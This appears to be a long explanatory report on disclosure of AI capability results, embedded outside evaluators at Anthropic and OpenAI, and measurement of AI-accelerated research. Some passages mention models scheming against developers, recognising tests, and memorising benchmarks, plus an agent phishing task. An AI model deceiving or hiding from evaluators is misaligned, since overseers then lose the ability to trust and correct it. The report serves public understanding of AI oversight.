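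They illustrate their model with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States privately believed it was far behind and built intercontinental missiles quickly. By 1961, when it learned its mistake, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Not knowing the rival's true capability made this race worse. But in October 1957 the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and the Americans, who were close behind, prioritised their delayed programme and launched their own four months later. Because these cases were chosen to illustrate the model, they don't test it. Neither model includes boasts that nobody can check, but the missile case suggests that they can be dangerous too. A developer that hints at a breakthrough could frighten its rivals more than an independent test of the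 same system would.

It isn't clear whether a small lead in building advanced AI would give a company a lasting victory. It hasn't guaranteed one so far, since DeepSeek caught up with o1 in months and the leading developers keep overtaking one another. That could change if a company's AI speeds up the company's research so much that a small lead keeps growing. A published measure of that speed-up could then reveal that the race was close just as a small lead was becoming decisive. Rivals can already see most of the capabilities of each other's products on sale without any publication.

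Both models also leave out governments and the public, who might use the same information to make the companies slow down. In their summary of the paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too much on any one model, including theirs. They point out that leading AI companies have regularly published capability results and still invested significantly in safety research, which the 2013 model doesn't predict.

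### Help for malicious users

A finding can help someone misuse an existing system without speeding up the next one. ARC Evals acknowledged that its research might make it easier both to develop dangerous capabilities in agents and to use them. One of its tasks was a targeted phishing attack, in which the agent tries to trick a particular person into revealing a password or other secret. A full record of a successful attempt could help a fraudster with no interest in building better AI.

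The two harms call for different precautions. If a test reveals a flaw in widely used software, delaying publication by a few weeks may give defenders enough time to repair it, after which the details are much less useful to attackers. A delay does less to prevent acceleration if rivals are already pursuing the same capabilities. A bare score might excite investors, but it gives a criminal little more than a hint about which model to try. There is little evidence on how much such hints help. OpenAI monitored forums after announcing GPT-2 and found almost no preparation for misuse, though modern agents can do far more harm than GPT-2 could.

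### The price of a day

Christiano also questioned how bad acceleration is. He argued that some of the time lost now would come back later, when it would be worth more. Suppose a publication brings AI progress forward by one day, and count the loss of that day as 1. If a fraction r of a day comes back later, when each day is worth v times as much as a day now, the net effect is:

net = rv − 1

Christiano guessed that work on language model agents would give back half a day later for each day of acceleration (r = 0.5), and that a later day would be worth about twice as much as an earlier one (v = 2). With those values the loss and gain cancel, so the acceleration does no harm overall. He was sympathetic to values of r from 0 to 0.9 and thought v could be much more than 2 in many cases.

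| Time given back (r) | A later day is worth the same (v = 1) | Twice as much (v = 2) | Four times as much (v = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

The case for a high r is that easy improvements run out. In 2023 companies were spending billions on larger models but, in Christiano's example, perhaps only millions on agents. If agents turned out to matter, a later rush of money would produce many quick improvements. Researchers who made some of those improvements early would leave fewer for later. He acknowledged that other people think progress now builds momentum and brings even more progress later, which would make r negative.

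Christiano's estimate of r = 0.5 was only for agents. Across all kinds of progress, r must average zero, because bringing everything forward by a day brings powerful AI forward by exactly a day. He thought r was above zero for software and for investment specific to machine learning, but well below zero for chips. His reasoning also implies that r for agents has fallen since 2023. It was high because few people were working on them, and companies now compete to build and sell them.

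There is better support for v. Christiano expected researchers to learn more about the risks once they could study dangerous behaviour in real systems, and governments to respond mainly to what AI can do. He thought a day of policy work in 2023 was worth well over two days a few years earlier, and expected that value to double several more times. The White House's order eight weeks after the Mythos announcement fits his expectation about governments. But a later day is valuable only if people use it well, and some may use it to race. Part of the later period Christiano had in mind has also arrived. If days in 2026 are already worth much more than days in 2023, losing time now matters more, and v has to be measured against that higher value.

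The formula covers only the harm from acceleration, not the benefits of public understanding. Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing capability information were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm. If better understanding cut the risk of disaster from 20% to 14%, as in the earlier example, acceleration would then add back only about 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points. A fairly moderate sceptic could think the benefits were a third as large as he guessed and the harm twice as large. The ratio would then be between 0.8 and 1.7, and publishing might do slightly more harm than good.

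### Ajeya Cotra's survey

In 2023 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy wanted to fund better measurements of what language models can do in the real world. She expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer, but thought the benefits would outweigh the harm. Before going ahead, she asked 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing extreme risks from AI whether it would do more good than harm.

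She was trying to avoid the unilateralist's curse. When several people could each take an action alone, the person who most overestimates its value is the most likely to take it, so a harmful action can happen even if most of them judge it correctly. If ten funders consider a harmful project and each has an independent 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A funder can guard against this by asking the others and dropping the project if most oppose it.

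Thirty people replied. Twenty-five were positive or leaned positive, one leaned negative, none were fully negative, and four didn't know. At first, only 16 had liked the proposal, and 11 had felt torn. Oliver Habryka, for example, was torn but leaned positive after thinking about it. He said it would matter what the money paid for. He thought a $5 million project to train frontier models on a wide range of games would be bad, but that smaller ones under $1 million were probably good.

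Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour, or 53%. A bigger weakness than the low response is that someone who hoped for a grant from Open Philanthropy might have hesitated to tell Cotra that the project was harmful. The survey wasn't anonymous, and her email began with "I want to launch". One critic argued that an independent party should have designed and run the survey, because Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field and had chosen whom to survey.

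Cotra tried to include several schools of thought. She disclosed that she was married to Christiano, whose organisation ran ARC Evals, and ruled out ARC Evals as an applicant for that reason. She has since joined its successor, METR, as she mentions in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

The survey is decent evidence that Cotra wasn't acting against the wishes of most people in her field. It is weaker evidence that they were right, since people who read the same essays and talk to one another can share the same mistake. The respondents also answered before METR's time-horizon chart existed, so they couldn't consider how investors would use it.

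### Which disclosures are worth their cost?

Christiano, Cotra and their critics mostly discuss publishing in general, but a single test can produce several things to publish. The table lists them roughly by how much publishing each one helps rivals compared with the public, starting with the safest to publish.

| What the tester publishes | What the public learns | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|
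| How many systems passed each task, without names | How far the field has got | That the task is possible |
| A named model's score, with the test conditions | Which developer has reached this level, and how reliably | A target, and the size of the gap |
| An account of strengths and weaknesses | Whether the score is a good guide to real use | Which failures to fix first |
| The tasks and the program that grades them | Whether other testers get the same result | Material for training |
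| Full transcripts | Whether the successes were real | Prompts, working habits and examples to imitate |
| The elicitation methods and harness | Whether the testers tried hard enough | A way to get more out of its own models |

ARC Evals chose a point partway down this list in 2023, when it reported on agents it had built from GPT-4 and Claude. It published 12 tasks and the number of agents that completed each one. It withheld the complete transcripts and its more detailed accounts of what the agents did well and badly. The team's best guess was that publishing everything would have reduced risk overall, and that most of the people affected would have approved. But some reviewers of the draft had serious concerns, and the team decided to be cautious until after more public discussion.

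Reporting only the number of agents also made it harder to turn the results into a contest between companies. One commenter had worried about such a contest and suggested publishing only the best result on each task across all the models. Policymakers would then see what AI could do, but not whose model had done it. However, without names, nobody can hold a particular developer responsible for a result.

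The redactions seem to have had fairly small effects on both safety and outside checking. *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* describes an independently built agent that reproduced results from the report. Anyone with similar skills could have done the same to get a better agent, so the missing details can't have protected much. They also didn't prevent an outsider from checking the work, although this would be harder with the much longer tasks and more elaborate harnesses of 2026.

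The table is ordered on the assumption that rivals gain most from things they can copy. A participant in another discussion suspected almost the reverse, that publishing a benchmark or a good result on it advances capabilities much more than publishing a simple harness that does well. Auto-GPT fits this suspicion because its inspiration was a short description in a system card, not a transcript. Redaction can stop rivals from copying a prompt or harness, but they can still be inspired by learning that something is possible.

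The effect of withholding material also depends on who still receives it. ARC Evals offered further access to safety researchers who asked, and planned to share some of the material with policymakers and AI companies. That makes sense if the main danger is that fraudsters or independent programmers will build on the transcripts. It does much less to prevent acceleration at the frontier, because AI companies are best able to use the transcripts to build more capable systems.

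## What are outside evaluators allowed to see and to publish?

A developer can keep its transcripts, forecasts and training records from rivals and still let outsiders check its claims. It has to show the evidence to an independent evaluator and let that evaluator publish a conclusion. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would let some evaluators work embedded inside the company, with access closer to an employee's. The companies' terms differ a great deal.

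### Four levels of access

Evaluators' access ranges from what any customer has to nearly what an employee has. More access lets them answer more questions about capabilities.

| What the evaluator can use | Questions it can answer | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface of a released product | What can customers do with the model today? | Whether the model lacks a skill or its safeguards block it |
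| An early checkpoint, before release | Is the coming model likely to be dangerous? | Whether the finished model will be stronger |
| Internal models, with their raw reasoning | How far ahead of its public products is the company? Did a model solve a task, remember the answer or cheat? | Whether the company has shown its strongest model |
| Nearly everything an employee can use, including training records and colleagues | Did the company test hard enough, and which results did it leave out? How much does AI speed up its research? | Anything the company excludes or hasn't noticed |

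An evaluator who has only the public interface can mistake a restriction, such as Claude Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research, for a lack of skill. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that evaluators need more than "black-box" methods, which consist of sending questions and reading answers, because some risks are visible only in a model's internals.

Raw reasoning is the full text that a model generates before answering, and developers usually hide it from customers. It can change how a score should be interpreted. For example, GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that the model had memorised details of a benchmark.

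Deeper access creates risks for both sides. Developers worry about leaks to competitors and attackers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators have secrets too. An evaluator who runs private tasks on a developer's computers has to trust the developer not to keep the tasks and train on them.

### What evaluators had before 2026

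The Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but didn't have the final version. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement from the time that the center would need to test that version, and do its own fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), before anyone could reliably judge the model's dangerous capabilities. METR later described its early testing for Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal. The companies gave it some nonpublic access and free computing credits, but made no formal commitment to continue.

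By 2025 early access was more common but could still be brief. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it gave outside assessors of o3, including METR, early checkpoints and then the final launch candidates, but METR had only a short time to test the model. The time evaluators get before a release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days. An evaluator with a few days can run an existing test in a standard harness, while one with several weeks can also study the failures, fix the harness and try again. A low score from a short test may therefore mean only that the evaluator ran out of time.

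Later that year Anthropic asked METR to review a model and a company report, which claimed that Anthropic's models posed no significant risk of acting autonomously in ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe. METR (2025) read the redacted and unredacted versions of the report and received further nonpublic evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review changed as a result. This kind of access lets an evaluator tell the public whether the redacted passages support the developer's conclusion, but the evaluator still relies on the developer to be honest about what other evidence exists.

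METR has also used such access to disagree with a developer. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the automated R&D section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk.

Government institutes have separate arrangements with developers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before and after release. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes the U.S. institute's first joint test with the UK's institute, in 2024, of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institutes reported that the model completed 90% of the cyber tasks for non-experts but only 36% of those at apprentice level. It did worse than human experts on biological research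 questions, but in some cases better when it had specialised software.

The public doesn't always learn this much. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports outside findings, including those of the government institutes, in its system cards "where possible and relevant". Some secrecy is reasonable, because a government can test a model against classified weapons knowledge that it couldn't show to a nonprofit. But government testers don't always see everything either. The UK institute couldn't verify OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5.

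### Is the final checkpoint too late?

A test of the final checkpoint can come too late because the company may already have used earlier checkpoints internally for months. The result can also mislead if the model recognises the test. Apollo Research (2026), which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to the model's internals.

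Training records can also show which behaviour the developer rewarded and when a model first acquired a skill. Suppose a model passes 20%, 35% and 50% of a set of hard tasks at three evenly spaced checkpoints. An evaluator who sees all three results, rather than only the last, learns that the skill was still improving steadily when training stopped, which is useful for predicting the next model's performance.

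Apollo Research argues for outside reviews of developers' training runs, though it concedes that developers know much more about those runs than outsiders do. A developer can't easily convince the public without revealing sensitive details, but an independent reviewer can examine those details and publish only the conclusion. Apollo adds that detecting scheming (a model secretly working against its developer's intentions) takes expertise that isn't central to building products. One outside group could develop that expertise and use it at several companies. Apollo thinks this would work only if such reviews became normal practice across developers. Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it would do some of the reviews itself, but its argument applies to any competent evaluator.

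Outside evaluators can test models at key points instead of watching every training run from start to finish. The UK AISI suggests testing when a model beats the previous best on general benchmarks, whether during training or after release. It also suggests testing after major changes, such as giving a model new tools, and after outside advances that might bring out new capabilities.

Good access doesn't guarantee a useful result. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raised this problem in September, after the companies had promised to let evaluators in. In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for example, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, examined OpenAI's internal records but spent only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so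 much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt said the agents' output was often wrong or missing key details. The investigation still revealed a great deal about the attack, but more time and staff would have made the evidence stronger.

Whatever access evaluators have, their test results may not apply outside the specific settings of the test. Alex Mallen, also of Redwood, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that making results apply more widely is very difficult. Embedded evaluators can partly get around this by looking at how staff use a model, but only if they are allowed to see records of that use and talk to the staff.

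### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic set out three tiers of outside evaluators on October 15, 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. Those in the highest tier have similar publication rights and also get employee-like access.

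METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier so far. Six of its staff have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic employees can share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks of its architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but will generally try to share those details when a question requires them.

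Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the level of risk, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the missing information. If METR objects, readers at least know that someone independent who saw the passage disagreed with its removal.

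Anthropic agreed to these terms after some resistance. A few days earlier, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and that readers be able to learn about any limits on access and any redactions.

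The dispute is hard to avoid because a fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, an estimate of how much computing power went into a model would help a competitor guess its cost and help an evaluator judge whether the next model is likely to be much stronger. In November, METR published a separate report on the pace of Anthropic's research, and Anthropic's redactions limited the estimates METR could print.

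### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16 in "Our first phase of embedded assessments". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise to give them access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data and technical documents. Each assessor's access depends on its task.

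Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would be able to tell. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and also has a preliminary agreement to assess monitoring. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the selected run and agreed limits. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October, as Mother Jones notes.

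Transluce, a research lab, will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI analyse and debug training runs. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, quotes OpenAI in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* as saying that the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards. The public may therefore learn much less from the programme about what OpenAI's unreleased models can do than about whether they behave as intended. METR's elicitation experiments might reveal some capabilities along the way, but nobody has promised a general measurement of OpenAI's strongest internal model.

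OpenAI has agreed on different terms with each assessor. Apollo has published its terms in some detail, so they are the easiest to compare with METR's terms at Anthropic. The table also draws on UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people; Reuters mentions no end date | Six people for four months |
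| Scope | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Four agreed claims, about specific models and periods |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, privileged legal information, model architecture | Information it can't share for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Conversations with staff | Much as between colleagues | With staff OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
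| Redactions | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
| What the evaluator can say about redactions | Whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions |

OpenAI has agreed not to withhold or redact information just because it is unfavourable. This commitment should prevent the kind of suppression that DeepMind's scientists described, but it is harder to enforce than a list of categories because almost any result about an unreleased model is commercially sensitive in some way.

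Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing what an OpenAI employee says in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer at Larkspur tells an evaluator that a new model finished a month-long project in three days. On Apollo's terms, the evaluator would need Larkspur's confirmation or independent proof, such as the project's logs, to publish the remark. On METR's terms at Anthropic, Larkspur could remove it only if it fell into one of the agreed categories. Apollo's rule makes sense because the engineer might be exaggerating. But much of what staff know about a model's abilities is never logged, and the company can keep it out of the report by declining to confirm it.

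### Did the companies keep their September promises?

On September 12, in his essay on slowing AI progress, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, so that they could watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same, and spoke of "employee-like access".

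Anthropic has mostly kept its promise. Less than five weeks after the promise, METR's team had nearly the same tools and contact with staff as the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish without approval. Its access excludes the model's architecture, but this is a fairly small gap for capability questions, since an evaluator can measure what a model does without knowing its exact design. A bigger limitation is that only one evaluator has this access. The arrangement is also voluntary, so Anthropic could end it if it regretted what METR published.

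OpenAI hasn't yet kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. These rules are much more restrictive than METR's proposal for private interviews.

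The missing messages matter because staff probably discuss surprising capability results in them well before anyone writes a formal report. A company has good reasons to keep some messages private, such as those about customers or legal advice, but it could exclude those subjects, as Anthropic does, without closing the whole messaging system to evaluators.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. These are fair points in defence of a first phase, which OpenAI had no legal duty to start. But Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's announcement cited the White House Accord but not Altman's pledge. The Accord asks only for an independent auditor or evaluator, so OpenAI could meet it with much less access than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz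 still welcomed the agreements and thought OpenAI had chosen credible assessors.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, about six weeks before it announced the agreements. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation.

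Korbak and Balesni both linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied.

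OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had all violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company described a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had discussed in their open letter, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report, based on people familiar with the matter, that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI told the newspaper that the misconduct went further.

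Both accounts may be partly true. An employee whose job includes helping an outside investigator could share something in good faith that the company considers off limits. But OpenAI hasn't published its findings, and the researchers have an interest in clearing their names, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR. That hasn't happened, and METR was among the four assessors announced in November. The dismissals may have a more lasting effect on other employees. The three researchers warned in their letter that former colleagues had become afraid to communicate, and an embedded evaluator learns much less if staff think a candid conversation could get them fired.

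OpenAI's approved lists might help here, because an employee on the list has clear permission to talk. Someone who isn't on it has less protection, since SB 53's ban on retaliation probably wouldn't cover an employee who confided in a nonprofit evaluator.

### Who pays the evaluators?

When a company can redact the evidence, readers have to rely on the evaluator's judgement, so they need to know whether the evaluator has a reason to please the company. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no money from AI companies and relies on donations from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute.

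METR still depends on the companies for access to their models and for free tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Even a company that has never paid METR could withdraw these if it disliked a report. METR's criticism of the February risk report is evidence that this dependence hasn't silenced it, and Anthropic later gave it more access.

In September, Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for this work, whereas the nonprofits Anthropic has approached would use their own funds. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025.

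A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture appears not to meet that standard. Anthropic's criteria also call for evaluators to have no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it could lose valuable joint business by publishing something damaging. Payment alone is less of a problem, since companies routinely pay the accountants who audit them, though that has also led to conflicts of interest.

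Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but Mowshowitz thinks its work at OpenAI looks like ordinary contract work. Since that work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, it doesn't serve as an independent check on the company.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, but acknowledges that the comparison isn't perfect. The biggest difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI can choose their evaluators and withdraw access after a bad report, while a bank can do neither with its examiners, who work for the government. Even under Illinois's audit law, developers will choose which auditors to hire.

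## How far does AI speed up the developers' own research, and can outsiders check?

METR had begun investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research before the company announced its first embedded evaluators. The speedup matters more than most test scores because it affects how soon the next systems arrive. If developers start making two years of progress in one, a government that expected a dangerous model in two years has only one year to prepare. Faster research also produces better models, which may speed up research again. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help.

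Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but they can't watch a company's researchers at work. The companies hold nearly all the evidence about how much AI speeds up that work, and the figures they have published measure several different things.

### The companies' own figures

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. The figure covers work at a level Anthropic calls AL4, where humans still supervise Claude. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure would be too high if they overrate their own contribution.

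Anthropic had published a different measure in June. *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI wrote much of it. Anthropic added that this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

Anthropic's September card for Opus 5.5 reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's research. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card estimates a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

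OpenAI said on September 6 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

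These claims can all be true, because each leaves a different thing unmeasured.

| Claim | What it measures | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development | Who does the work | How much faster the work goes, and how much it matters |
| Eight times as much code per engineer | The volume of one product | The quality of the code, and all research that isn't coding |
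| No sustained doubling because of AI | The pace of overall progress | How much of the work AI does |
| OpenAI has a research intern | How hard a task the system can manage | How much staff rely on it, and the effect on overall progress |

The share of a company's projects that AI leads doesn't show how much AI speeds up its research. A system could lead a quarter of the projects and barely change the pace if they were routine, or lead none and double the pace by helping every researcher.

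The largest figures come from Anthropic's staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives 12 as the maximum, not the average, and reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers.

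Even if the staff were right, the company wouldn't improve its models 12 times as fast. Suppose AI speeds up a fraction f of the work behind each advance by a factor s, and the rest, such as waiting for experiments to run, takes as long as before. Then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does 52% of the work (f) 12 times as fast (s), the overall speed-up is only 1.9-fold. Even if AI did that 52% instantly, the speed-up would be only about 2.1-fold, because the other 48% would take as long as before. A company's future pace therefore depends heavily on whether AI can also speed up that 48%.

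In a May review, METR (2026) had already objected to the use of a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It criticised the sample size and the coarseness and framing of the questions, and pointed to its own research on how badly people estimate gains from AI. It also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work. For METR's updated review, Anthropic provided the survey questions, details of follow-up with participants and some results of its internal monitoring for acceleration, none of which it had published.

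### What METR did at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any change was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to prevent further acceleration. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, past measurements of how efficiently it trains models, and forecasts for a future model. It also shared internal analyses, surveys, and figures for computing power, spending on AI agents and staff numbers. METR held about 15 interviews with key staff, on topics agreed in advance that excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide relevant information.

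Two Anthropic researchers met with METR often, collected data for it, did some of the analysis and gave feedback. METR believed the two knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. Their help probably made the assessment much better, but the people METR was assessing also partly shaped how it saw the evidence.

For the main measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models after October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

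METR judged that Anthropic's use of AI had probably caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Infobae reports that METR roughly estimated AI's share at 80%. METR was confident that Anthropic hadn't simply begun to increase its training computing power faster. Staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far, but METR saw some signs that these would soon matter more.

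Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. Most METR staff on the project came to hold this view, but they still disagreed among themselves.

METR explains that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress depends on computing power as well as ideas. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. These low expectations make it less likely that METR simply found what it was looking for.

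### How solid is the doubling?

The weakest part of the calculation may be the baseline METR uses for the latest year, which is the period before October 2025. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. For example, if the index rose by 10 points a year in that period but would normally have risen by 13, a current rate of 19 points a year would be about 1.5 times the normal pace instead of 1.9 times.

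The index also concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Since developers have made the most progress on such tasks, research that calls for judgement may be speeding up less. METR recognises this problem too, but says its estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has sometimes understated how quickly the models' real-world effects were growing.

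Attributing the acceleration to AI is harder than measuring it. Faster growth in computing power was ruled out, but Anthropic could still have progressed faster because it hired good people or had a few good ideas. METR could examine these explanations using records of staff numbers and of who contributed to which advance, and the interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace. But nobody can run Anthropic for a year without AI for comparison, so the 80% remains a judgement.

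That judgement also helps reconcile METR's report with Anthropic's statement in September. If 80% of the extra progress in a 1.9-fold speed-up came from AI, AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7, a large effect but less than a doubling. The two organisations also used different data. Anthropic's card for its Haiku 5.5 model gave an overall figure of 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released.

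### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress at a doubling. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions for meeting it in the version that took effect in July. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating the work, not to more computing power or other inputs.

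In the registration document for its share sale, published the same week as METR's report, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks the company already has. She works at METR but had no part in the project and hadn't seen the unredacted report.

Her reading is reasonable, but the published numbers don't confirm it. METR's confidence interval extends well below 2 as well as above it. METR also compared the latest year with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic progressed especially fast for a period before AI contributed much, the policy would require a higher current pace than METR's comparison suggests.

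The second condition is also open to interpretation. A contribution of 1.7 isn't enough if AI must account for the whole doubling, but METR's finding probably satisfies the condition if AI only has to be the main plausible cause. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood under the policy.

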